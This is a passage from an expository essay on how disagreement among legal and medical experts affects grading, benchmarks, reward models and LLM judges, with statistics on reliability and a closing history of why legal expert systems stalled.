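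A developer can partly test for this with a pair of answers like the two that differed only in whether they mentioned the insurance. If a reward model writes that Answer B loses because of the imaginary decision, deleting the decision should weaken its preference for Answer A. If it doesn't, the stated reason may not have affected the preference, or a second reason, such as the remark that the clause is normal, may have been enough without it. Deleting the remark alone, and then both together, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The developer can repeat this test on thousands of answers because the model, unlike a lawyer, doesn't remember the earlier versions.

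## Expert disagreement: error, differing standards and opposing roles

A developer may know exactly why one lawyer preferred an answer and still find that another lawyer prefers the other answer for equally clear reasons. How the developer should respond depends on why they disagree, which a table of scores does little to show. One lawyer may have made a mistake, or both may see the same faults but apply different standards. The law may support both conclusions, or the lawyers may represent clients with opposing interests.

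### Why lawyers disagree

Some disagreement comes from individual experts being inconsistent. A lawyer might read the software supplier's contract on Monday and find the £5 million limit acceptable, then reread it on Friday, having forgotten it, and find the limit dangerous. If such slips go in both directions, collecting more judgments will cancel them out. Measuring them requires having the same person judge the same thing twice, because one judgment per lawyer can't distinguish a slip from a difference of opinion.

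Experts also differ in severity. Two examiners may rank a pile of scripts identically although one of them gives every script three points more. If both have marked enough of the same scripts, a statistician can estimate the difference and subtract it. That puts their marks on a common scale, but no number of scripts can establish whose standard a bare pass should require. German examination law tolerates this difference. As Nagl explains, examiners set their own standards for a task and must apply them to every script alike, but two examiners needn't share a standard. An examiner may be harsh, but not only on Fridays. (Comparing answers in pairs avoids the problem, because an examiner who deducts three points from everything still picks the same winner.)

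The law itself often allows more than one defensible answer. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis* (Berman and Hafner, 1989) describes a hypothetical American home buyer who asks whether a house has water problems. The seller's broker truthfully answers, "Not to my knowledge." Weeks later the basement floods, and preventing another flood will cost over $20,000. A court could reasonably hold that brokers are liable only for lies. It could also reasonably hold that this broker should pay, because brokers can spot defects that buyers miss and can spread the losses over all their customers. Polling more lawyers would only measure more precisely how opinion divides. If 27% of 100 lawyers take the less popular view, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Polling 10,000 lawyers would reduce it to under one point without changing the strength of the minority's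 argument.

Finally, lawyers disagree because they have opposing roles. The buyer's lawyer will argue that brokers have a duty to inspect, and the broker's lawyer will deny it, but each would argue the opposite for the other client. Leith's view of law as adversarial fits such cases well. Outside court, too, a software supplier's lawyer would strike out a £5 million limit that the customer's lawyer wants to keep. A collection of such edits, however large, mostly reflects how many lawyers represented each side. Recording whom each lawyer represented, in one extra field, would explain most of the disagreement.

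Studies of marking often group some of these sources of disagreement together. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton attributed more than half the variation in the grades that many readers gave the same student papers to random error or readers' idiosyncratic preferences. Adding more readers would reduce the effect of both on an average grade. Reducing the effect of random error is clearly desirable, but an idiosyncratic preference may be a rare but considered opinion.

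### What an average of 17 professors measures

The best-known figures on disagreement among law teachers come from Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968). Sixteen US law schools put the same one-hour question in their final contracts exams, and each school supplied five answers. The professors then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. Nagl, who puts the number of professors at 17, reports a reliability of 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all their grades.

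The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This follows from splitting the variation in one professor's grades into two parts. If the total is 1, 0.58 reflects differences between answers that all the professors respond to, and 0.42 is peculiar to that professor. Averaging the grades of *k* professors leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the peculiar part to 0.42/*k*, provided that the professors' peculiarities are independent. With three graders, the peculiar part is 0.14, so the reliability is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.14), or about 0.81. With 17, it is about 0.025, and the reliability is 0.96 (as it would be with 16, one for each school). Most of the improvement comes early, since seven graders are enough to reach 0.90.

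A reliability of 0.96 means that if another 17 similar professors graded the same answers, their average grades would correlate with the original ones at about 0.96. The average is therefore very stable, but it can still be wrong, because averaging grades, like pooling lawyers' preferences, doesn't remove shared mistakes. Klein and Hart found that the professors' average grade correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer, 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting and 0.63 with the average grade from two laymen. Answer length and the student's law school admission test score, neither of which requires reading the answer, together predicted the professors' average slightly better than the laymen's grades did, with a correlation of 0.68.

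Some of this has an innocent explanation. A student who notices more issues has more to write, and a layman can recognise a clear argument. In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) found that, among essays on the same exam question, high grades went to students who concentrated on major issues and argued both sides. The professors evidently shared some proper legal standards. The link between handwriting and grades is harder to defend, and adding more professors as graders would not have weakened it.

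The formula also treats graders as interchangeable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Noise in Law School Grading* describes a study in which Adam Chilton and colleagues argue that some law professors are better graders than others, meaning that their grades correlate more closely with students' final grade averages. If so, a panel could do better by giving those professors more weight. But a final average consists largely of other professors' grades, so this measure favours professors who agree with their colleagues. A professor who was right when everyone else was wrong would be rated a bad grader.

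### One script, 15 grades

For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking, a different grade"), Hufeld had 23 people mark scripts from a beginners' mock law exam in Munich. Each person marked ten of the 15 scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no points scheme, and Hufeld deliberately didn't tell them how to mark. German law exams are graded from 0 to 18 points, with 4 as the pass mark. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script received grades from 4 to 14.

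Because 6.47 is the gap between the extremes, it overstates how far two graders usually differ. The average standard deviation for a script was 1.85 points, so two graders picked at random would differ by about two points. That can still change the result for a script near the pass mark. Four of the scripts had a failing average, yet 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

A rough test using Hufeld's data also suggests that differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement between graders. Two graders marked the same ten scripts and gave them averages of 8.4 and 4.7 points, with the milder grader giving the higher mark every time. Adding 3.7 points to each of the harsher grader's marks would make the averages equal, but the two would still disagree on individual scripts. They gave one script 11 and 3 points, so the adjusted marks would still be 4.3 points apart. They gave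 another 8 and 7, so the harsher grader's adjusted mark would be 2.7 points above the milder grader's. Hufeld similarly concludes that some graders are stricter in general and that individual graders particularly like or dislike some scripts, regardless of their usual strictness.

The marks can't show whether a grader who disliked a script misread it or had a sound objection. Goethe University Frankfurt warns in its grading guide against marking rigidly by the sample solution. A grader who followed that advice and one who kept closely to the sample could differ by several points on an unusual script, even if neither was careless.

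A more explicit standard reduces the spread. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, studied another German mock exam and concluded that marking with a points scheme is more objective. According to Nagl, the grades spread over 5.25 points in a group without a scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. Nagl also cites a Thai study in which agreement among three bar examiners, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Agreement improved because the standard was settled in advance, not because more grades were collected, but this doesn't prove that the grades became more accurate.

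### Three coders and one Copyright Act

Experts who write rules can disagree in many more ways than experts who give grades, because a grade reduces an opinion to a number. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants independently turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into code. They had already worked together on a larger project of this kind, and they had up to seven and a half hours for each week's provisions.

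In the first week, the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement without communicating. Before the second week's work, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms, then wrote their rules separately again. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms or rules that two coders shared by the average number they had written. They repeated the measurement after tidying the code, for instance by standardising tenses and removing words such as "the".

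| Average similarity | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

After agreeing on a list of terms, the coders predictably used the same terms, but their rules still differed greatly, which is the more interesting result. The experiment had only three coders and used different provisions each week, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

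The low figures also exaggerate how far the coders disagreed about the law. "If A or B, then C" can be coded as one rule or two. Both versions always give the same result, but the measure counts them as different. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), which first reported the experiment, suggested three likely causes of the differences: the complexity of interpreting statutes, the level of detail each coder chose, and the features of the coding language. Of these, only differences of interpretation are necessarily disagreements about the law.

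The main example in *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation* (Huggins, Witt and Burdon, 2024) falls somewhere in between. Section 40 allows "fair dealing" with a work, such as limited copying, for the purpose of research or study. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another used a separate term for each. The paper argues that only the separate terms fit the case law, because the court in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* considered research and study separately. For a student copying a chapter, both versions would give the same answer, since either purpose is enough. The difference matters more to a business whose purpose is doubtful, because the single term lets it answer yes to one loose question, whereas a court would test each purpose in turn.

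Another difference looks more like a mistake. Section 40 lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two coders recorded these as obligations and the third did not, although Witt and colleagues say that "shall" makes them mandatory. A majority vote would have corrected this. For "research or study", a vote could easily have produced the wrong reading, since a coder who didn't know the case had little reason to separate the terms. Coders also can't ask a court to settle a doubtful reading in advance, because Australian courts may rule only where an immediate right, duty or liability is at stake.

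The three versions at least showed that there was something to discuss, which coders who see only their own version may never suspect. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, had 15 teams turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool for advising the public. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped. The participants didn't notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

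Experienced bankruptcy lawyers might have done better than the law students. But collecting more versions may not remove errors that mostly run in the same direction. Most of the tools were too strict, so a majority vote among them would probably have been too strict as well.

### Agreeing on sentences before writing the rules

Builders of legal expert systems usually avoided disagreement by relying on one expert or on their own reading of the law. The Nationality Act program followed Sadri's reading, and the Latent Damage System used Phillip Capper's expertise. Split-Up's researchers interviewed Renata Alexander for its rules on which assets a court can divide. Two systems did include opposing sides. HYPO generated arguments for both, and the builders of LDS, a separate system for product liability, interviewed both lawyers and claims adjusters. Even then, the choice of experts was not neutral.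 Berman and Hafner note that the insurance industry funded the product liability research, and they thought lawyers for injured people were much less likely to have such a system soon.

Berman and Hafner proposed using the process of building an expert system to produce agreement on criminal sentencing. Some judges put most offenders on probation and others hardly any. In British Columbia, judges could already consult a database of more than 40,000 sentencing decisions. A judge entered the crime and four facts about the offender, such as age group and previous serious convictions, and saw how often courts had given each kind of sentence in matching cases.

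Berman and Hafner considered this useful, but pointed out that if judges are inconsistent, a summary of their past sentences may not contain a meaningful pattern. Suppose half the judges give two years in prison for a certain burglary and the other half give probation. The average is a year in prison, which none of them thinks is right. Adding more cases would make the average more stable but no better justified.

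They suggested that judges should instead work out the rules together and regard the resulting system as their own. In a simplified example, illegal use of a firearm counts 0.5 towards the conclusion that an offender is dangerous, and a drug offence also counts 0.5. The system combines two such weights by adding the second to the first after reducing it by the share already established:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

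Under another rule, the system recommends prison if the total reaches 0.7. It would therefore recommend prison for an offender with both offences, but not for an offender with only one. A judge who found this too harsh could say which weight or threshold was wrong, and the other judges would have to defend it. Berman and Hafner saw this pressure to discuss norms as the main benefit. Judges could still reject the system's advice.

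The proposal was only a sketch, and it assumed that the judges could agree. Berman and Hafner cite a US military command system that, according to the computer scientist Rob Kling, couldn't succeed until officers with different battle doctrines agreed on what data they needed. They reply that in sentencing, agreement is the purpose of the project, so a failure to agree would at least show where the judges differ. The method suits judges who differ in severity, because they all have the same role. It would make little sense to have prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate a common set of weights, because the court relies on them to disagree.

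### One coherent expert or several

A better reason than convenience for relying on a single expert is that combining experts can produce advice that most of them reject. Suppose the wording of the software supplier's insurance policy is unclear, and three lawyers all accept Rule 1, which is to negotiate if the exposure is excessive and insurance does not cover it.

| | Is the exposure excessive? | Is it uninsured? | Advice under Rule 1 |
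|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | yes | yes | negotiate |
| Blake | yes | no | sign |
| Costa | no | yes | sign |
| Majority | yes | yes | sign |

Two of the three lawyers advise signing. But a majority also thinks the exposure is excessive, and a majority thinks it is uninsured. Applying Rule 1 to those two opinions produces advice to negotiate. The program's answer would therefore depend on whether its builder polled the lawyers on the conditions or on the conclusion. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, which can arise in any court with several judges. Polling 300 lawyers would not help if they divided in the same proportions. Each lawyer working alone would have given the supplier advice that followed from their own opinions.

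A single author can also explain how the rules fit together and take responsibility for changing them. Every user gets the same standard, as German law requires of an examiner.

But an expert's judgments can be coherent and still wrong. The teams in the Bankruptcy Code experiment were confident in their mistakes, and a program repeats a mistake in every case it handles. Huggins and colleagues describe Australia's "robodebt" system, which embodied a flawed interpretation of social security law and raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect welfare debts. It led to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. An official with the same misunderstanding would have affected only their own cases. A program based on a single expert's judgment also hides defensible alternatives. If Blake had written the rules alone, the supplier would have read "sign" and never learned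 that Ahmed would have negotiated.

A reasonable compromise is for one lawyer to write the rules and for others to look for flaws in them. If a colleague points out that Rule 3 compares a limit in dollars with revenue in pounds, the author should correct the rule. If the colleague would instead call exposure excessive at half a year's revenue, the author can keep the rule but record the objection, and the program can display it whenever it would change the advice. An objection made on the customer's behalf belongs in a separate program for customers. This process takes more of the experts' time than consulting one person, and the author still has to decide which objections point to mistakes.

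## How training data treats disagreement among experts

A developer who collects judgments from dozens of lawyers must decide before training whether to keep their disagreements or average them out. Many projects publish a single figure for how much their experts agreed, and researchers often treat it as the most they could expect of an LLM judge.

### Agreement figures in current datasets

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who judged the same task and the same two quality levels. Because the lawyers had mostly read different versions of the answers, this comparison measures agreement that, for example, excellent versions are better than good ones, rather than agreement about a particular pair of texts.

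Other legal studies had experts mark answers or check them against criteria. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues wrote 413 research questions on US law with yes-or-no criteria for *Legal Research Bench* (2026), and had three attorneys apply 341 of the criteria to models' answers. For *LEXam* (2025), a collection of Swiss law exams, three legal experts marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues collected three blind reviews, with marks out of 100, of each of 45 solutions to German law cases for *BenGER* (2026). Two lawyers marked models' answers to Greek bar exam questions for *GreekBarBench* (2025).

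*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored packaged "skills" for AI agents that do medical research.

| Study | What experts judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | which quality level was better | share matching the majority of the others | 66.2% |
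| Drozdov and colleagues | whether an answer met a criterion | Cohen's kappa | 0.64 |
| *LEXam* | exam answers, 0–10 | weighted kappa | 0.49 |
| Nagl and colleagues | case solutions, 0–100 | intraclass correlation, one reviewer | 0.63 |
| *GreekBarBench* | exam answers, 1–10 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | whether an answer met a criterion | share of cases without a split | 77.5% |
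| *MedSkillAudit* | agent skills | intraclass correlation, one expert | 0.30 |

The last column doesn't show that Greek lawyers agree more than Swiss ones, because the same marks can produce very different figures depending on how agreement is calculated. The experts in *LEXam* reached a weighted kappa of 0.49, but their marks correlated at 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. If one expert is always two points stricter, weighted kappa counts that as disagreement but correlation does not. For the German solutions, Nagl gives a single-reviewer figure of 0.63, which rises to 0.84 for the average of three reviewers, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Those reviewers' highest and lowest marks were still 23.9 points apart on a typical solution.

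The figures also depend on what the experts were given to judge. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two attorneys agree on 83% of criteria. If each passes half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.66. If each passes 90%, chance would produce 82%, and kappa falls to about 0.06.

The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) explains it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than between graders. If answers contribute a variance of 100 and graders 50, the correlation is 100/150, or 0.67. In a more uniform class, where answers contribute only 25, it drops to 0.33, even if the graders behave as before.

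Some projects select for agreement from the start. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and left out strategy, negotiation and client counselling. Their agreement score of 0.64 therefore covers the part of legal research where disagreement should be rarest. Projects also differ in the kind of judgment they collect. PRBench, whose legal part has 500 tasks, scores answers against experts' criteria, while GDPval, which covers law among other professions, has experts compare outputs. Agreement between experts therefore means agreement on criteria in PRBench and on preferences in GDPval.

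Comparisons between machines and people need the same care. Drozdov and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of criteria, while the attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. Nagl objects that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and some arithmetic supports him. If pairs drawn from three people agree on 83.4% of yes-or-no verdicts, all three must agree on about 75% and split two to one on the rest. Each attorney is then in the majority about 92% of the time. That figure is inflated because each attorney's own vote helps to make the majority, but agreeing with the majority is still clearly easier than agreeing with one colleague.

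### Splits among HealthBench's physicians

HealthBench has enough data to study why experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Steady differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was explained by neither.

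The paper attributes this remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to chance lapses. That overstates the disagreement, because some answers meet a criterion that others miss, and the statistical model has no term for the answer to separate those differences from disagreement. A rough correction uses how often two physicians disagree. If they split on 22.5% of cases, their disagreement contributes a variance of 0.225/2, or about 0.11, which is around 60% of the total of 0.18.

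There is no way to tell how much of that disagreement was considered opinion. Exactly two physicians judged each case in 94.1% of cases, so nearly every split is one against one, and no physician judged the same case twice.

The more useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information that somebody could have supplied. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The split rate was 28.0% where such information was missing, compared with 13.4% where medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit a real medical uncertainty, but make different assumptions about a missing fact. Lawyers might also make different assumptions about the software supplier's insurance if the question never mentioned it. Missing information is associated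 with much higher odds of disagreement, but the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody has tested whether adding the missing facts would make physicians agree.

### Two camps or a hundred waverers

Suppose 100 lawyers compare Answer A with Answer B, and 60 choose A. The profession may be divided, with 60 lawyers who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B. Or all 100 may be wavering, each with a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day. The Bradley–Terry formula fits both professions with the same gap between the two scores:

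uA − uB = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

Asking each lawyer to judge the same case twice can distinguish the two professions, which one vote per lawyer can't do. Every lawyer in the divided profession makes the same choice both times, while a lawyer in the wavering profession does so with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Ten lawyers would be enough when the professions differ this sharply, since the chance that ten wavering lawyers all repeat their choices is about 1 in 700.

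Real professions probably lie somewhere in between. If each lawyer has their own probability *p* of choosing A, then

(chance that one lawyer agrees with themselves) − (chance that two lawyers agree) = 2 × variance of *p*

The difference is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 for the divided profession and zero for the wavering one. A developer can estimate both terms from a modest number of repeats if the file records who cast each vote.

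According to studies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reached the reference diagnosis on only 48% of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline condition. When pathologists saw the same atypia slides again, they repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time. The two figures come from different comparisons, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but they suggest that pathologists waver a lot. Disagreement in psychiatry is harder to interpret because a patient may describe their symptoms differently to a second clinician. In field trials of the diagnostic manual DSM-5, kappa for major depression was 0.28. The agreement figures for lawyers in the table all compare different people, so they can't distinguish camps from waverers.

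How much of the disagreement is preserved also depends on what the developer stores. Individual votes can reveal camps, especially if the same lawyers judge many pairs and those who prefer A tend to agree with each other on other pairs. Vote totals preserve the 60 to 40 split but not the camps. A file that records only "A won" loses the split too, and without other constraints, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model puts A's score infinitely far above B's because A wins every recorded comparison.

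Even when the stored gap is right, the model may rarely write Answer B after training. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β is the strength of that penalty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, training that reaches its optimum produces a model that writes A exp(0.41/β) times as often as B. With β = 1, the ratio is 1.5, the same as in the lawyers' votes. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and Answer B nearly disappears. That is a good outcome if the 40 lawyers who preferred B had overlooked something, but not if they belong to a respectable school of thought.

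### Three Thai examiners and 26 LLM judges

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a minority view disappearing in this way, though in grading rather than training. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official grading regulation and a model answer.

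The examiners agreed fairly well except on one question, about whether a change of directors protected a company from a seller's claim. Three candidates reached the right result but argued from section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code without naming section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that was decisive in the model answer. The regulation gives a right result 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. It doesn't specify which scores apply when an answer omits the decisive section.

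| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Every explanation from these three models named section 1023/1, so the models had identified the same omission as Examiner A but treated it as less serious.

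Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8. Sixteen of them averaged within that range. Another three judges fell between the majority and minority readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to Examiner A, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its marks were erratic elsewhere too. No judge consistently reproduced the minority reading, and the 22 included large and small models from many companies, so a panel of different models wouldn't have restored it.

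Developers tend to make this worse by choosing as judge the model that agrees best with the experts' average. On the first answer, that average is 5.3, so a judge that copied Examiner A would be 4.3 points away from it, while one that copied Examiner B would be only 1.7 points away.

A more elaborate check, the alternative annotator test, can also favour the middle. It sets one expert aside and asks whether the judge or that expert comes closer to the others' marks. *LEXam* used a version that measures the distance to the others' average, and its panel of three models beat the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of 50 answers. Applied to the first Thai answer, that version would let a judge that gave 5.5 beat every examiner:

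| Examiner set aside | Average of the other two | Examiner's distance | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| B (7) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C (8) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The judge wins with a mark that none of the examiners would have given. Nagl and colleagues used the same family of tests and found a different weakness in their main judge, which could stand in for three of five reviewers on solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, but for none of the five on solutions written by models alone. Five reviewers are too few to establish either result firmly, but the failure is worrying because the answers a developer scores in training all come from a model.

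The Thai evidence consists of one examiner's dissent on three answers to one question. Examiner A was only slightly stricter than the others on the remaining 12 answers, which suggests that A had a specific view about missing authority rather than being strict in general. But nobody asked A to mark the answers again or checked how many other Thai examiners would agree with A.

### Disagreement settled before scoring starts

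Rubrics can hide disagreement more thoroughly than averages do, because the person writing the rubric settles the disagreement in the process. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers would advise the software supplier not to sign the contract as drafted, and the other 40 would advise signing to keep the customer. One of the 60 writes the rubric and includes the criterion "advises against signing as drafted". All 100 lawyers could then agree on whether each answer meets the criterion, giving a kappa of 1, even though 40 of them think it shouldn't be in the rubric.

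Before anyone drafted the criteria for *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen and colleagues had legal experts agree on standards for common situations, such as missing facts, urgent deadlines and law that varies by jurisdiction. They then merged several experts' drafts, which is a sensible way to catch one person's omissions. But the merged rubric doesn't show whether a criterion appeared in every draft or was kept after experts disagreed about it, and an LLM judge applies the criterion the same way in either case.

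For *Legal Research Bench*, the attorneys who wrote a question decided which criteria were necessary for a correct answer, and at least one other attorney reviewed their work. The kappa of 0.64 measures agreement among attorneys applying the finished criteria, not whether they would have chosen the same ones. That choice matters a great deal because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a single criterion that another attorney would have left out can make a correct answer fail. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points on average but got only 42.9% of questions fully right.

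A developer could measure how far lawyers agree on which criteria to include by having them write rubrics independently and comparing the results, much as Witt and colleagues compared three coders' versions of the Copyright Act. Any project that merges several drafts into one rubric already has drafts to compare. Another check, which takes less work, is to show a finished rubric to lawyers who didn't write it and ask which criteria they would remove or reverse. Storing their answers beside each criterion would let a later user separate faults nobody would defend, such as "cites a decision that doesn't exist", from criteria lawyers might dispute, such as "advises against signing".

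### Keeping individual votes and predicting splits

The simplest remedy is to store every judgment with an anonymous code for the person who made it. HealthBench did this, which is why outsiders could analyse its disagreements. Akarajaradwong and colleagues released their examiners' scores with 1,164 comments on specific passages in the answers. The comments can show whether two low marks have the same cause.

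Models can learn directly from data that keeps each annotator's label. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict each annotator's label separately, on tasks such as recognising hate speech. It predicted the majority's label as well as or better than models trained only on majority labels, and its uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreements more closely. In the same year Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published a system that lets a developer pick a "jury" of people whose predicted votes count. The juries that practitioners picked changed 14% of the system's classifications. These tasks draw on ordinary people's sensibilities, and many people can label one comment. Legal datasets have far fewer judgments per answer, so a model would have less data from which to learn each lawyer's views.

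Predicting where experts will split may be harder still. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the HealthBench texts. Their score was the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen split case above one on which physicians agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Simple features such as length scored 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers who predicted disagreement about photographs of diabetic eye disease had reached 0.78. HealthBench's use of only two physicians per case may explain part of the failure, because a third physician would have disagreed in many of the cases recorded as agreement.

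A more modest approach is to accept several answers when testing a judge. Nagl cites research in which judges chosen for agreeing with raters who had to pick a single label performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a test that accepted several reasonable ratings. For the contested Thai answers, a judge could pass if its mark fell in either of the examiners' ranges and fail if it gave the compromise mark of 4, which fits neither reading. Somebody would have to decide which ranges are defensible, because otherwise careless marks would be accepted too.

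### Recording context and adjudicating the rest

When experts disagree because their situations differ, recording the situation should help more than modelling the experts. Drozdov and colleagues attach a date to questions whose answer may change, so that an attorney's answer based on last year's law counts as an error rather than a disagreement. Fields for the jurisdiction and the client would similarly record differences in place and in lawyers' roles.

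Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing, which supports recording more about the case. The evidence for recording more about the expert was weaker, since judging within one's own specialty had no detectable effect on disagreement. But the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged, so they could have missed a real effect. Law also differs from medicine because a lawyer's role changes what counts as a good answer, whereas two doctors normally want the same thing for the patient. None of the legal studies in the table reports whether agreement rises once role or jurisdiction is known.

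In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the case, or a senior person decides it. It works best when the disagreement comes from an oversight. In 2018 Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google had eye specialists discuss photographs they had graded differently. Many of the differences came from tiny lesions that a grader had missed or marks on the image mistaken for disease. A model tuned on some of the agreed grades became more accurate, although the researchers had also given it sharper images. Nagl reports that the new US bar exam, NextGen, will use independent double grading with adjudication for written answers.

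The contested Thai answers would instead need an adjudicator to make a rule about how much to deduct for the omission, since all the examiners could see that the section was missing. The Bar Council has the authority to make that rule for its own exam, and candidates would benefit from knowing it. A data company that resolves a dispute between two lawyers has no such authority over the law, and a court may accept the losing view next year. If the developer stores the original judgments beside the adjudicated one and notes whether a lawyer changed their mind or was overruled, later users can tell whether the adjudication corrected a mistake or chose between two views.

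### Training a model to present both positions

The most natural way to handle a defensible alternative is to include it in the answer. The supplier would learn that many lawyers would refuse the clause as drafted, that others would sign to keep an important customer, and which facts should determine the choice. Bench-Capon and Sergot wanted something similar from rules for and against applying a legal term, and HYPO produced it from precedents.

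Developers can already ask for this in a prompt. Nagl and colleagues told models that where several views were defensible, they should set out the main positions, argue for one and follow it consistently. They didn't test the instruction's effect, and none of the studies in the table trained a model to do this. Conflicting sources seem to be hard for current models. Every model tested in *Legal Research Bench* did worse on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities. Answers to those questions were fully correct 20.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the others.

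A training set could make use of a divided vote. When lawyers split 60 to 40 and repeated judgments show two stable camps, the developer could have one lawyer from each camp write the best short case for their view. A rubric would then award points for stating each case fairly and for naming the fact that would change the advice. Rewarding such answers by preferences alone would be risky, because an answer with two positions is usually longer and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to favour length.

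The model might also learn to present two sides of every question. A supplier who asks whether a cited court decision exists needs a yes or a no, but a model rewarded for balance could invent a dissenting view, or an authority to support one. The training set would need plenty of settled questions where answers lose points for presenting a second position.

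## Users, money and upkeep as rival explanations of the stall

Open texture, tacit knowledge and disagreement made legal expert systems hard to build well, but they may not be why people stopped building such systems. Software also disappears when few people want it, when grants run out, or when nobody pays to keep it current. If the nature of law caused the stall, expert systems for factories and banks should have thrived while legal ones faded. Legal programs that mostly avoided the three obstacles should also have thrived.

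The stall has no exact date. Leith recalls that by 2000 most people had replaced the term "legal expert system" with the more modest "decision support system". But *Building sustainable free legal advisory systems* (Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung, 2018) reports considerable work on legal expert systems until at least the early 2000s.

### Programs without users

Leith thought the failure came mainly from the ambition to formalise lawyers' skills and knowledge, and to that extent he agreed that the obstacles mattered. But much of his account is about people who never asked for these programs. Designers rarely studied what their users needed, although this would have been normal practice in any other branch of computing.

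Leith's examples include MYCIN, a medical system that did well in the laboratory but went unused on hospital wards. Its developer, Edward Shortliffe, attributed this largely to experts deciding for themselves how to work and ignoring a tool that didn't directly help them. A legal example is CASE, which David Bainbridge designed to help magistrates with sentencing. A magistrate considering probation could use it to look up the relevant provisions and summaries of appeal cases. CASE never got past the demonstration stage. Leith cites earlier research suggesting that technical law wasn't the difficult part of a magistrate's job. If so, CASE would have failed even if all its rules had been right.

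Few developers tested their programs properly or let others do so. The team behind Dendral, a chemistry system, wrote that users didn't always report back and took this partly as a sign of success. The developers of Prospector, a mineral exploration system, had to deny that it was a "hundred million dollar success story". The legal systems disappeared, and without tests nobody knows whether most of them gave bad advice or good advice that no one wanted.

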